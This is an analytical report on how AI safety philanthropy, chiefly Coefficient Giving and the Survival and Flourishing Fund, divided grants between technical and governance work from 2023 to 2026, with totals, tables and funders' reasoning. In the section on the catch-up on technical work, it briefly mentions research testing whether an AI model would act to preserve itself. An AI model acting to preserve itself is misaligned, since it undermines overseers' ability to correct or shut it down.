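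RAND also received $2.5 million in May 2025 for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he chose. He used it for several projects, including technology policy training and a research center on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025). Good Ventures' *GovAI* (2025) lists a $2.8 million grant in June to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Good Ventures recorded two more grants to GovAI earlier in the year, totaling $3.0 million. GovAI trains people as well as doing research, so some of this money supports field-building.

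These governance grants from 2025 add up to about $30 million, a fifth of what the governance team gave that year, and the table may leave out some larger grants. It therefore shows what big grants pay for, but not how the total divides.

The same caution applies to 2026. The technical grants that Coefficient Giving has announced for Resolution, Redwood and Jacob Tsimerman's institute total at least $240 million, compared with $68 million for Epoch. That would put the governance share at 22%, or 46% without the Resolution grant. Coefficient Giving chose these examples for a post that may not cover policy work at all, so large policy grants could easily be missing.

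### The split in 2025 and its direction

The two team totals for 2025 give the best available estimate:

governance share in 2025 = 140 / (140 + 157) = 140 / 297 ≈ 47%

The true figure by team is slightly higher, because the governance team gave "over" $140 million. A larger uncertainty is that teams fund some work outside the area they are named for. If a quarter of the governance team's money, $35 million, went to field-building, leaving it out would lower governance's share to 40%. If that $35 million instead went to evaluations and security work that belongs on the technical side, the share would be 35%.

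The governance share could also be higher. If the technical team spent as much on benchmarks in 2025 as in 2024, and those benchmarks count as governance, the share would rise to 56%. None of these adjustments uses a published breakdown for 2025, so they show only how far the share could move. A governance share between about 35% and 56% is plausible, and technical work is slightly more likely to have received the larger share.

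The direction of change is clearer between 2024 and 2025 than over the whole period. The technical team's giving rose from 27% of the $168 million total to 45% of the $351 million total. This comparison holds whether or not the totals include governance, as long as Coefficient Giving defined them the same way in both years. Everything else in the totals grew more slowly, by about 59%, from $122 million to $194 million. This fits what Berger wrote in early 2025, that technical spending had been too slow and Coefficient Giving was trying to catch up.

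Governance's share of combined technical and governance giving probably fell from 2024 to 2025. The rise in the technical share of all giving doesn't prove this, because field-building's share could have fallen instead. The governance team's 2024 total would settle the question. Technical giving grew 3.4-fold, so the governance share fell if the governance team gave more than about $41 million in 2024. If the published totals include all governance work, $41 million would be only a third of non-technical giving in 2024, whereas governance made up 72% of it in 2025. If governance also made up 72% in 2024, its share of the combined giving fell from 66% to 47%.

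The 2023 share of 43%, which probably describes the same funder, is too close to the 2025 share of 47% to show a longer trend, given how differently the two were calculated. The 2023 figure is based on grants sorted by category and leaves out two large multi-year grants to CSET, while the 2025 figure counts everything each team funded. In dollars, both kinds of work clearly received several times more in 2025 than in 2023.

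The grants announced for 2026 weakly suggest a further move toward technical work. Coefficient Giving has already announced $240 million in technical grants, so it would need about $214 million in governance grants to keep the governance share at 47%. Funding for Epoch accounts for $68 million of that, and the remaining $146 million could easily fit within a yearly total of more than $1 billion. The evidence therefore supports a nearly even split in 2025, probably after a shift toward technical work, but not a reliable figure for 2026.

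## Why does Coefficient Giving fund both kinds of work?

The nearly even division in 2025 doesn't seem to have been a goal. Coefficient Giving has published reasons for funding each kind of work, but no target for how much each should get. Its most direct explanation for funding both came in March 2026, when Berger wrote in its annual letter that it had no "single theory of change for how to make AI go well" and was, for now, spreading its funding across work that looked useful in many different futures.

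Earlier explanations were narrower, and factors other than strategy also shaped the split. Good grantmakers were hard to hire, and Good Ventures didn't want to pay for everything its advisers liked.

### Why research came before advocacy

Muehlhauser first set out Open Philanthropy's reasons for making governance grants in the winter of 2020–21. He opened with a US program, begun in 1991, that helped former Soviet states dispose of nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a task force whose findings alarmed two influential senators. The senators then created the program, which went on to dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser told this story to show how much a well-placed policy grant can achieve, not to argue for AI arms control.

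By then Open Philanthropy had made 37 grants at least partly for governance work, 17 of them in 2020. Recipients included CSET and other Washington think tanks, the Oxford researchers at GovAI, and the career advisers at 80,000 Hours. Most of the money was for research, field-building, and training or advice for governments and companies. Muehlhauser funded advocacy only for the few goals he and his colleagues already felt confident about, such as better ways to confirm that an advanced AI system is reliable.

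He was cautious because of what he called "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser illustrated the cost of this uncertainty with two imaginary grants of $1 million. Each has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, but the second also has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm:

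first grant: 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit

second grant: (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit

The second grant is twice as likely to help as to hurt, but it is worth only half as much as the first. Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in governance than in technical alignment research. If a proposed law turns out to be a bad idea, a study of it can still be useful, but a successful campaign for it would do damage.

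Muehlhauser's reasoning had changed little four years later, when he posted *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). He wrote that Open Philanthropy was still very unsure how large the risk was, which dangers mattered most and what would reduce them, so it had put most of its AI money into developing talent and basic knowledge, and less into advocacy for particular measures. Its grantees did advocate policies, sometimes opposite ones. But he now thought that leading AI companies needed substantial regulation, though his first account had listed tighter regulation among the goals that might backfire.

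### The catch-up on technical work

*Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) argued for spending more on catastrophic risks in general. The FTX Future Fund's collapse had more than halved the money Berger expected the field to have in future, so he estimated that each extra dollar should do more than twice as much good. Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks, including biological ones, over the next few years if it could find good enough grants.

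Berger said AI risk had become easier to work on, and his evidence was all political: new legislation, high-level international meetings and government AI safety institutes. He also admitted that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly. Between 2019 and 2022, its grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold while the number of program staff only doubled.

A year later, in March 2025, Berger was more pessimistic about policy and more hopeful about research. He wrote that policymakers had been less interested in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have made developers assess the risks of their models, and a well-organized lobby against safety regulation had appeared. Berger wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped and helped cause the backlash. Meanwhile, AI models had become capable enough for researchers to test old predictions,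 such as whether a model would act to preserve itself.

Berger gave two reasons why technical spending had been so slow. The results of earlier technical grants had disappointed Open Philanthropy, and its staff didn't notice quickly enough that better models had changed what research could achieve. Senior people were also hard to hire. A search for an outside expert in technical safety failed, and Favaloro took over the grants only in late 2024. The low technical total for 2024 therefore reflects unfilled jobs as well as judgments about the research, so it isn't good evidence that Open Philanthropy preferred governance.

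Berger wrote in the 2026 letter that Coefficient Giving's technical team concluded in 2025 that the field no longer lacked promising research directions and mainly needed money and people. Coefficient Giving also changed how it approved grants from its large call for technical proposals that year so that the team could move faster. Berger didn't describe either change as taking money from governance work.

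### Shorter timelines and new donors

By September 2026, one of Coefficient Giving's two stated reasons for growing so fast was that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, might arrive within a few years. But its technical and governance teams hedge across different timelines, while a separate team plans for the shortest ones. Coefficient Giving also thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

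The other reason was that many new donors might start giving. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years, when there may be much more of it, because organizations need time to hire and plan. Nobody knows how much the new donors will give. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the potential at $40 billion a year and ties it to the stock-market listings of two companies.

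Coefficient Giving makes the same argument about global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, expects donations to rise there too, and wants to create projects now that future donors can expand. The argument supports giving sooner, but it favors neither technical work nor governance.

### The case for a separate US policy team

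Coefficient Giving says it took US policy away from Muehlhauser's team partly because of his workload, and that he helped recruit Caleb Watney to get the portfolio "off his plate". Watney argued that the US would need capable institutions to handle AI, that many of them don't exist yet, and that philanthropy could help build them.

The team's strategy is to build support in both parties. *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, a Coefficient Giving job notice from summer 2026, lists among the team's aims stronger policy organizations and coalitions for AI governance that would survive a change of power. Coefficient Giving doesn't say in the notice that the strategy is a response to the backlash Berger described in 2025, but it would address that backlash.

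It would also address a weakness that Muehlhauser pointed out in November 2024. Most people in AI governance were left of center, as were most of their contacts, so he considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected.

### Why money waits on grantmakers

In May 2026, Muehlhauser argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the main limit on funding was having too few staff to make grants. He wrote that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

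The shortage was worse because Muehlhauser's team had shifted toward creating organizations, which takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant. He wrote that, to make room for this work, the team had closed a request for proposals, evidently the AI governance call that ended in January 2026. The call closed on the date Coefficient Giving had advertised, but governance groups lost an open way to apply for its money. Coefficient Giving still expected its governance giving to grow in 2026.

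Readers of Muehlhauser's post had doubts. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He also pointed to SFF, where he has sometimes worked as a grantmaker. SFF hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that look good and short of money. Alexander asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same.

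Muehlhauser replied that a good organization may still have a funding gap for several reasons:

- It may want money from other donors so that it depends less on Coefficient Giving.
- Its extra projects may do some good but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting in the queue for a renewal.

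He added that SFF mostly responds to applications, while his new hires would spend much of their time working out what was missing and finding founders. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

Alexander's list is also small relative to the budget. Five grants of $10 million would use about 5% of the roughly $1 billion that Muehlhauser expected to move in 2026. But Alexander's broader point still holds, because Coefficient Giving chooses its own standards for funding. It could spend faster with the same staff if it accepted weaker projects or checked them less. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker on Muehlhauser's team, said that AI safety funders were investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

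Marcus Abramovitch disputed the claim by estimating grantmakers' workload. He assumed about 1,400 full-time workers in AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. At around ten workers per organization, each grantmaker would be responsible for about three organizations, and many of their grants would be simple renewals. He argued that one person could surely handle more.

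A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as "cb" replied, in a personal capacity, that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong one to use. The grantmaker said the relevant number was how many people *could* work in the field if someone funded them, and that finding those people was much of the job. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, and thought that if there was more money than good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

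The dispute depends on whether creating organizations works well enough to justify the staff time, as Aaron Scher, another commenter, pointed out. Muehlhauser reported strong success so far but published no figures. The number of applicants doesn't resolve the dispute either. Coefficient Giving extended its deadline because it had too few applications, but it eventually received more than 1,500, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted in June. Evidently, it is short of people who meet its standard for this particular kind of grantmaking.

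Which team gets the new staff affects the split between technical and governance funding. Two more grantmakers on the governance team, each granting $30 million a year, would add $60 million to the team's annual giving, which was a little over $140 million in 2025. Not everything on Muehlhauser's wish list would count as governance, though, since it includes technology for monitoring a model's written reasoning as well as a scorecard for AI companies.

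### What Good Ventures won't pay for

Coefficient Giving recommends grants, but its donors decide what to fund. In 2024 one of them, Good Ventures, announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller areas, some of them related to AI. According to *An update from Good Ventures*, these areas made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. The announcement also named one new area that Good Ventures wouldn't start funding, research on whether AI systems could have moral status.

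Moskovitz explained in the comments that each unusual cause took his time and energy and hurt his reputation, and that these were bigger problems than money. He had also been deferring to his advisers on grants that he wasn't convinced by. He thought research on digital minds, for example, would encourage people to see AI safety as a worry about conscious machines. He wanted more funders to share these burdens, and he said AI safety deserved more of his limited attention than other areas did.

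Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone, said he had heard that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work that was even slightly right of center. Muehlhauser rejected that claim in November 2024, but said Good Ventures had told his team that it wasn't the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He described the boundaries as fuzzy and didn't say which kinds he meant.

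They also disagreed about the effect of Good Ventures' reluctance. Habryka argued that because other donors turn down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, the reluctance cut the money available and discouraged founders from working with the political right. Muehlhauser answered that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, ready for such work, but that his team couldn't find enough promising projects.

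Neither published a list of proposals that would settle the disagreement, and neither was neutral. Open Philanthropy had stopped funding some of Lightcone's programs, and Muehlhauser was defending his employer. Both could be right, since founders may not propose projects that they expect the largest donor to refuse.

Good Ventures has since relaxed these limits. According to an October 1, 2025 update to the original announcement, Good Ventures was open to supporting work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy grants case by case. Coefficient Giving hasn't said how many such grants followed.

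The limits affected governance more than technical work, so they probably lowered governance's share of Good Ventures' money. They also make Coefficient Giving's public grant lists less complete for right-of-center policy, because those lists generally omit grants paid by other donors. Berger acknowledged in 2025 that the distribution of grants no longer simply reflects what Open Philanthropy's leaders would freely choose.

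### Shares in AI companies

Coefficient Giving's investments in AI companies could have given it a financial reason to prefer some policies. For example, if it owned part of a company that audits AI models, a grant to a group campaigning for compulsory audits could raise the value of its shares.

In October 2026, Coefficient Giving adopted a rule that reduces this conflict. It will give future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient Giving therefore won't profit directly if its policy grants make the companies it invests in more valuable. An existing policy on personal investments bars its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, or in any company on the basis of inside information.

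The equity rule covers the investments that Coefficient Giving makes, but not the fortune behind its grants. Berger wrote in March 2024 that the assets available for giving still depended somewhat on the share price of Meta, which develops AI. Coefficient Giving has also supported the malaria charity for 15 years. If the donated shares replaced grants that it would have made anyway, a rise in their value would still free up some of its budget.

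### Is there a rule for the split?

No Coefficient Giving document cited here sets a target for the governance share. In his first account, Muehlhauser wrote that his estimates of how much each grant supported governance had no official role in budgeting, and that yearly spending depended heavily on staff time and available opportunities. The review of 2023 described a formal process for dividing money between global health and catastrophic risks, but described no similar process for dividing money within AI.

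Coefficient Giving's general principle is to equalize marginal returns, as Berger's 2026 letter describes it. An extra dollar should do about as much good in one area as in another, and if it doesn't, money should move toward the area where it does more. For areas without clear data, Berger's review of 2023 assumes by default that when a field's funding falls by 1%, the next dollar becomes about 1% more valuable.

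Together, these two ideas imply a formula, although Coefficient Giving hasn't published one or said that it uses one. Let T and G be the total money that technical and governance work receive from all funders, and let t and g be numbers for how valuable each kind of work is. The next dollar is then worth t/T in technical work and g/G in governance. The two are equal when:

G / (G + T) = g / (g + t)

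Suppose Coefficient Giving has $300 million to give, while other funders provide $100 million for technical work and $20 million for governance. If both kinds of work are equally valuable, each should end up with $210 million, so Coefficient Giving would give $190 million (63%) to governance and $110 million to technical work. If better AI models made technical research twice as valuable as governance work, Coefficient Giving should reduce governance's share of its funding to 40%.

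The same principle can therefore justify quite different splits, depending on t, g and what other funders do. Coefficient Giving hasn't published its own estimates of t and g, and its staff may not make any. Berger wrote in 2026 that he wanted to pay less attention to marginal trade-offs and more to ambitious new projects, because many of the best past grants went to organizations that his staff first had to help create.

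## How do other philanthropic funders divide their money, and why?

No other philanthropic funder is known to divide its money as evenly as Coefficient Giving did in 2025. SFF's largest grants went mainly to technical work in 2023 and mainly to governance in 2025. Schmidt Sciences funds only research, while the Astralis Foundation and the Future of Life Institute lean toward governance. Longview Philanthropy moved more AI money in 2025 than any of these four, but publishes too little to show how it divides that money.

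### SFF's yearly totals

SFF relies on donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. SFF's chart, as Manifund reports it, shows $33 million for 2023, $41 million for 2024, $35 million for 2025 and $64 million for 2026.

The 2023 figure is about $9 million below the one in the 2026 history of the field, and SFF's grant lists suggest that the lower figure leaves out Lightspeed Grants, a separate process that Tallinn also paid for. The grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) add up to about $20.5 million. For the second half of the year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) expected to distribute $21.3 million, including $9.6 million from Lightspeed. The total for the year is therefore about $41.8 million with Lightspeed and $32.2 million without it, close to the two published figures.

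Nearly all of the growth in 2026 came from a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz. He is funding $29.0 million of the main round, and Tallinn is funding $34.1 million, almost exactly the amount SFF recommended that Tallinn give in 2025. So 46% of the round now comes from the same fortune that funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants.

### How SFF's recommenders allocate money

SFF relies on part-time evaluators called recommenders, twelve of them in 2025. For each application, a recommender enters how valuable the first dollars would be and how quickly that value falls as the grant grows. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn, each time giving a slice of money to the application where that recommender values the next dollar most. The recommenders argue about the results and revise their numbers. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how much he wants to defer to each recommender, and he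 can adjust the final amounts.

This method favors projects that one recommender loves over projects that everyone mildly likes. In 2025, for example, one group of recommenders gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $46,000 and another gave it $1.56 million. SFF also simulates a recommender who holds everyone's average opinion, which gave MIRI nothing. Replacing two or three recommenders could therefore change SFF's split a lot, even if Tallinn's views stayed the same.

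One recommender criticized the process in *SFF is very suboptimal* because nobody follows an applicant from year to year, most recommenders have never made grants before, and they lack information that professional grantmakers have. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who has been a recommender three times, wrote that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but that by 2025 many good applicants were growing beyond what SFF could support.

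Since 2025 SFF has also made some grants as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. Matching pledges made up $9.7 million, or 28%, of SFF's 2025 recommendations. SFF intends them to make grantees less dependent on its own process and to bring in a wider range of donors. The critical recommender liked the idea but called the implementation "a mess" and doubted that most colleagues understood it.

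### What Tallinn wants to fund

Tallinn's published priorities, as Manifund summarizes them, fall into two groups. The first would restrict AI through liability and labeling laws, datacenter certification, speed limits, veto committees, and off-switches. The second is constructive work on healthcare technology, "positive moralities", safety specifications for AI, controls built into hardware, and AI that assists human intelligence.

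Most of the first group is governance work, though building an off-switch takes engineering. The second group is more technical, but it includes healthcare AI, which isn't safety research in the usual sense. Neither group includes interpretability, a staple of technical safety work. A recommender who followed these priorities closely would probably fund more governance than technical work.

Tallinn can also act without the recommenders. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT, although the recommended amount was $223,000. He has also promised at least $5 million for a prize of up to $20 million, which would reward AI companies for starting to inspect one another's security before they deploy new models. Such inspections are technical governance because they depend on an agreement between companies and the inspectors would need to be engineers.

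### SFF's largest grants, classified

A breakdown of the 2025 round by cause puts about $29 million in AI and $2.6 million in biosecurity, but it doesn't separate technical work from governance. The table below separates them for the 20 largest grants in each of 2023 and 2025, which account for 73% and 58% of the money recommended in those years. The 2025 amounts come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

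The sorting follows a few rules:

- Amounts are what SFF recommended, in thousands of dollars. Some recipients got more through advance payments.
- Grants to the same recipient in both halves of 2023 count as one. Lightspeed is left out.
- Each recipient goes where most of its work was that year.
- Evaluations count as technical, and forecasts of AI progress as governance.

| Kind of work | 2023 | Total | 2025 | Total |
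|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | ARC Evals 3,247; FAR.AI 2,432; Redwood Research 1,098; CHAI collaboration 631; Apollo Research 605 | 8,013 | FAR.AI 919; ACS Research 706; Eisenstat Research Program 593 | 2,218 |
| Governance | Centre for Long-Term Resilience 829; Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity collaboration 522 | 1,351 | AI Futures Project 2,035; AI Policy Institute 1,635; MIRI 1,607; RAND 1,022; Foundation for American Innovation 777; Center for AI Safety Action Fund 772; GovAI 756; Oxford China Policy Lab 719 | 9,323 |
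| Mixed | Center on Long-Term Risk 1,327; Center for AI Safety 915 | 2,242 | Palisade Research 1,133; CivAI 600 | 1,733 |
| Field-building and regranting | Lightcone Infrastructure 2,143; FAR Labs 1,063; Arkose 683; PIBBSS 646; Long-Term Future Fund 564 | 5,099 | Lightcone Infrastructure 1,311; PIBBSS 1,014; Tarbell Center 783 | 3,108 |
| Other causes and general forecasting | Manifold Markets 1,241; ALLFED 1,159; SecureDNA 803; Church Lab 700; The Unjournal 565; SecureBio 548 | 5,016 | SecureDNA 1,500; SecureBio 754; Metaculus 750; Ovelle Bio 667 | 3,671 |
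| All 20 | | 21,721 | | 20,053 |

Leaving out the mixed grants, the governance shares are:

2023: 1,351 / (1,351 + 8,013) ≈ 14%

2025: 9,323 / (9,323 + 2,218) ≈ 81%

That is a very large change in two years. Splitting the mixed grants equally between the two sides narrows it only slightly, to 21% and 77%.

The 2023 figure is the weaker of the two because it depends heavily on one grant. ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, received over a third of the technical money. If evaluations are counted as governance work, the share for 2023 is 49%.

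The 2025 share falls to 49% only if one counts both the AI Futures Project and MIRI as technical, which is much harder to defend. The AI Futures Project writes scenarios of how AI might develop and what governments could do about it. MIRI did mathematical alignment research for most of its history, but by 2025 it was mainly campaigning for an international halt to the development of superintelligence and working out how to verify one.

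At least eight of the ten next-largest recipients in 2025 also worked on policy, institutions or company accountability, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Encode and the Simon Institute. One exception was METR, which does technical work and received $548,000. SFF also made many grants to individual alignment researchers, mostly below $300,000. The matching pledges do not explain the result, because the governance share of the largest grants would have been 84% even if no outside donor had claimed any pledges.

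SFF hasn't attributed the swing to a change of strategy. The swing is consistent with Tallinn's interest in restricting AI, but different recommenders chose the grants in the two years, and there were many more policy groups to fund by 2025.

### The Freedom, Fairness and Main tracks

Since 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has run two groups of recommenders in addition to its main one, focused on fairness and freedom. Its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) calls these values "crucial to humanity's survival and flourishing in the era of AI technology". The table compares how much each group recommended, in millions of dollars.

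| Recommenders | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom Track | 14.0 | 2–4 | 31.2 |
| Main Track | 15.0 | 10–20 | 13.5 |
| Fairness Track | 1.8 | 2–4 | 8.0 |
| Simulated average of all recommenders | 3.6 | none | 10.4 |

The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gave the Main Track the largest planned budget because it covers every value that SFF cares about. But the Freedom Track received almost half the money, about eight times the highest amount estimated for it.

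The 2026 track totals can't be converted into a governance share, so they don't show a further move toward governance. Recommenders in every track can fund any application that already has a fast "speculation grant", and in 2025 Freedom Track recommenders supported plenty of work that wasn't about freedom. They provided nearly all the money for ACS Research, a technical group, and for MIRI. Across the eleven technical and governance grants in the 2025 column above, governance received 82% of the Freedom Track's money and 92% of the Main Track's.

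The 2026 round also went less smoothly than earlier ones. In September, the head of the company that runs SFF's rounds admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", and that some applications recommended by evaluators hadn't gone forward. The company doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It asked a panel of nine outside organizations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The company's policy on public debate is more likely to affect advocacy than laboratory research, so it may have slightly reduced the governance share.

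### Funders with a region or a political aim

The Astralis Foundation leans toward governance more clearly than any other large private funder. It supports AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and helps build AI safety and governance capacity in Europe. Its named grantees include the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute, which works on international governance.

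In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals worth around $10 million, the Astralis Foundation explains why it works outside the two leading AI powers. It argues that AI is more likely to go well if "a wider range of democratic countries" shapes it. Smaller countries help supply chips, and they could also test models independently or act as neutral parties to check whether the US and China are keeping an agreement. The aim is political, though some of this work would need engineers.

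Political independence matters to Astralis too. It pools money from more than a dozen donors, none dominant, and refuses donations from major AI companies, their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy. A group that advises regulators can use such money without seeming to speak for an AI company. By August 2026, Astralis had "mobilized" over $60 million that year and planned to reach about $100 million by year's end. Some of that money may not reach grantees in 2026, because its goal of $100 million in grants is for 2027.

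Macroscopic, which helped Astralis with the call, is harder to classify. Its AI interests are preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between advanced AI systems. Work on cooperation can be technical (game theory and experiments) or governance (diplomacy). But Macroscopic names only one AI program on its staff page, AI governance, so governance probably gets the larger share. It planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, in grants of $100,000 to $15 million. Part of that is for other causes, including animal welfare and "reason & democracy", so the AI total is likely to be lower.

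The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spends much of its effort on its own campaigns and research. Recent projects on the home page of the Future of Life Institute include an index of AI companies' safety and a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", under the slogan "Fighting for a human future". Its grants are fairly small, at $7.08 million in 2025:

- The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, which does both kinds of work, received $2.3 million.
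- IASEAI, an international association that brings together researchers and policymakers, received $1.95 million.
- HITRECORD, a media company, received $1 million.
- Five other grants shared the remaining $1.8 million.

FLI also donated to SFF's 2023 rounds. In the second half of that year, 90% of FLI's $1.5 million went to three policy groups: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, The Future Society and the Oxford China Policy Lab. The rest went to AI Impacts, which studies how AI might progress. FLI has since paused its PhD fellowship while it reassesses the program. Its only open program pays people who make online content about AI risk, including what FLI calls the industry's "race-to-replace".

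### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences pays for academic science, so its $10 million for AI safety in 2025, spread over 27 grants, went to research. In 2026 it held three calls for proposals, on the science of trustworthy AI, interpretability, and safety when many AI systems interact. It ran the call on interacting systems with partners including Google DeepMind, and together they offered up to $10 million.

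This money would put Schmidt Sciences' governance share close to zero, but that is weak evidence of how it judges governance, because a foundation for scientific research was never likely to pay for lobbying or policy advice. Its other AI work mostly supports beneficial uses of AI and faster progress in AI capabilities, so safety is a small part of its work.

Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn also gave to a research fund started by leading AI companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund raised over $10 million and supports work such as independent evaluations. Tallinn has therefore given more to technical research than SFF's lists show.

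### Funders that publish too little to classify

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors. It designs a giving strategy for each one and recommends grants, so its split between technical and governance work depends partly on what its clients want. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, and its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months. Longview publishes no breakdown of its AI giving by kind of work.

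JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. It has made more than 150 grants with roughly one full-time employee. It helps pay for technical research through the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of AISTOF's giving isn't itemized anywhere, so this one example isn't enough to show whether it favors technical research or governance.

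AISTOF's size is uncertain. The fund says it has raised over $30 million, which is hard to compare with the $47 million that Manifund's database lists it as giving.

Three smaller funders base their grants more on the people than on the subject. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund, which covers topics from loss of control to the verification of international agreements. It has backed Apollo Research and an organization that supports AI whistleblowers. BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200. Its larger awards help people move into AI safety or biosecurity, so much of its money goes to field-building. On Manifund's platform, individual regrantors decide on grants independently, within days. Deciding quickly and trusting individuals doesn't in itself favor technical or governance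 work.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

For years, individuals and new projects went to the Long-Term Future Fund for small grants. The payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants worth $12.2 million in the 16 months from January 2022. The fund gave around $5–6 million a year through 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. Its parent, EA Funds, closed it in August 2026.

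The outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, grants to for-profit companies, and grants for policy-adjacent work. US charity law limits lobbying but allows most policy research, so the friction over policy may have come as much from the host's caution as from the law.

Grants to individuals often paid for independent technical research, so the same friction could hold back both technical research and governance work. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the fund closed because of governance work. Its giving had already fallen by about 80%, so the closure removed little money from either.

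The fund's remaining money, around $3.7 million, went to two successors. About $0.9 million started the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds also runs but with a full-time head. It funds both technical and governance work. The other $2.8 million was for existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Several of the old fund's managers planned to continue part-time there or at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, an earlier spinoff.

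Lightcone Commons uses a method similar to SFF's, but it is open to any donor and aims to hold a round every month. Its main purpose is to stop donors from waiting for one another. Early investors in a business get more shares for their money, but a donor who waits may find that someone else has already paid for the project. Lightcone Commons therefore splits a project's cost among the donors who want to fund it, in proportion to what each is giving that round. If one donor is giving $10 million and another $5 million, and both want to fund a $300,000 project, the first pays $200,000 and the second pays $100,000.

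This rule doesn't favor technical work or governance, but the choice of evaluators could. At least two of Lightcone's evaluators, Mowshowitz and MIRI's president Nate Soares, were also SFF recommenders in 2025, and another heads the Transformative AI Fund. Tallinn and Moskovitz are both donors. An applicant turned down by one of these funds may be assessed by the same people at the next.

### Do smaller funders offset Coefficient Giving's split?

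SFF made the field's lean toward technical work stronger in 2023 and slightly weaker in 2025. If the 43% governance share for 2023 describes Open Philanthropy, adding SFF's largest grants lowers it:

2023: (18.4 + 1.4) / (18.4 + 1.4 + 24.6 + 8.0) = 19.8 / 52.4 ≈ 38%

For 2025, adding SFF's largest grants to the totals for Coefficient Giving's technical and governance teams raises the share from 47% to 48%:

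2025: (140 + 9.3) / (140 + 9.3 + 157 + 2.2) = 149.3 / 308.5 ≈ 48%

So SFF's sharp shift toward governance moved the combined share by only about one percentage point. Even if all of the $34.3 million SFF recommended in 2025 had gone to governance, that share would have reached just 53%.

Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF gave about $105 million to AI safety in 2025 but haven't published how they divided it between technical and governance work. Counting Schmidt Sciences' $10 million as technical, governance's share across all the funders covered here would be 35% if the whole $105 million went to technical work and 60% if it all went to governance. The actual share is probably nearer the middle, but nobody outside those three funders can check.

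The offset could be larger in 2026. Astralis and Macroscopic together planned to direct up to $200 million, three times SFF's total, and both seem to lean toward governance. But Coefficient Giving expected to give over $1 billion, and its largest announced grants were technical.

Smaller funders can fill particular gaps more easily than they can rebalance the whole field. In 2025, SFF gave $777,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank, when Good Ventures was wary of some right-of-center policy work. SFF also supports groups that lobby, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. For a group like that, a second willing donor can matter much more than a one-percentage-point change in governance's share of funding.

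Many grants from other funders go to groups that Coefficient Giving also funds. FAR.AI, GovAI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy all received money from both Coefficient Giving and SFF in 2025. A second donor can make such a group more independent, but it doesn't add a kind of work that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, had missed.

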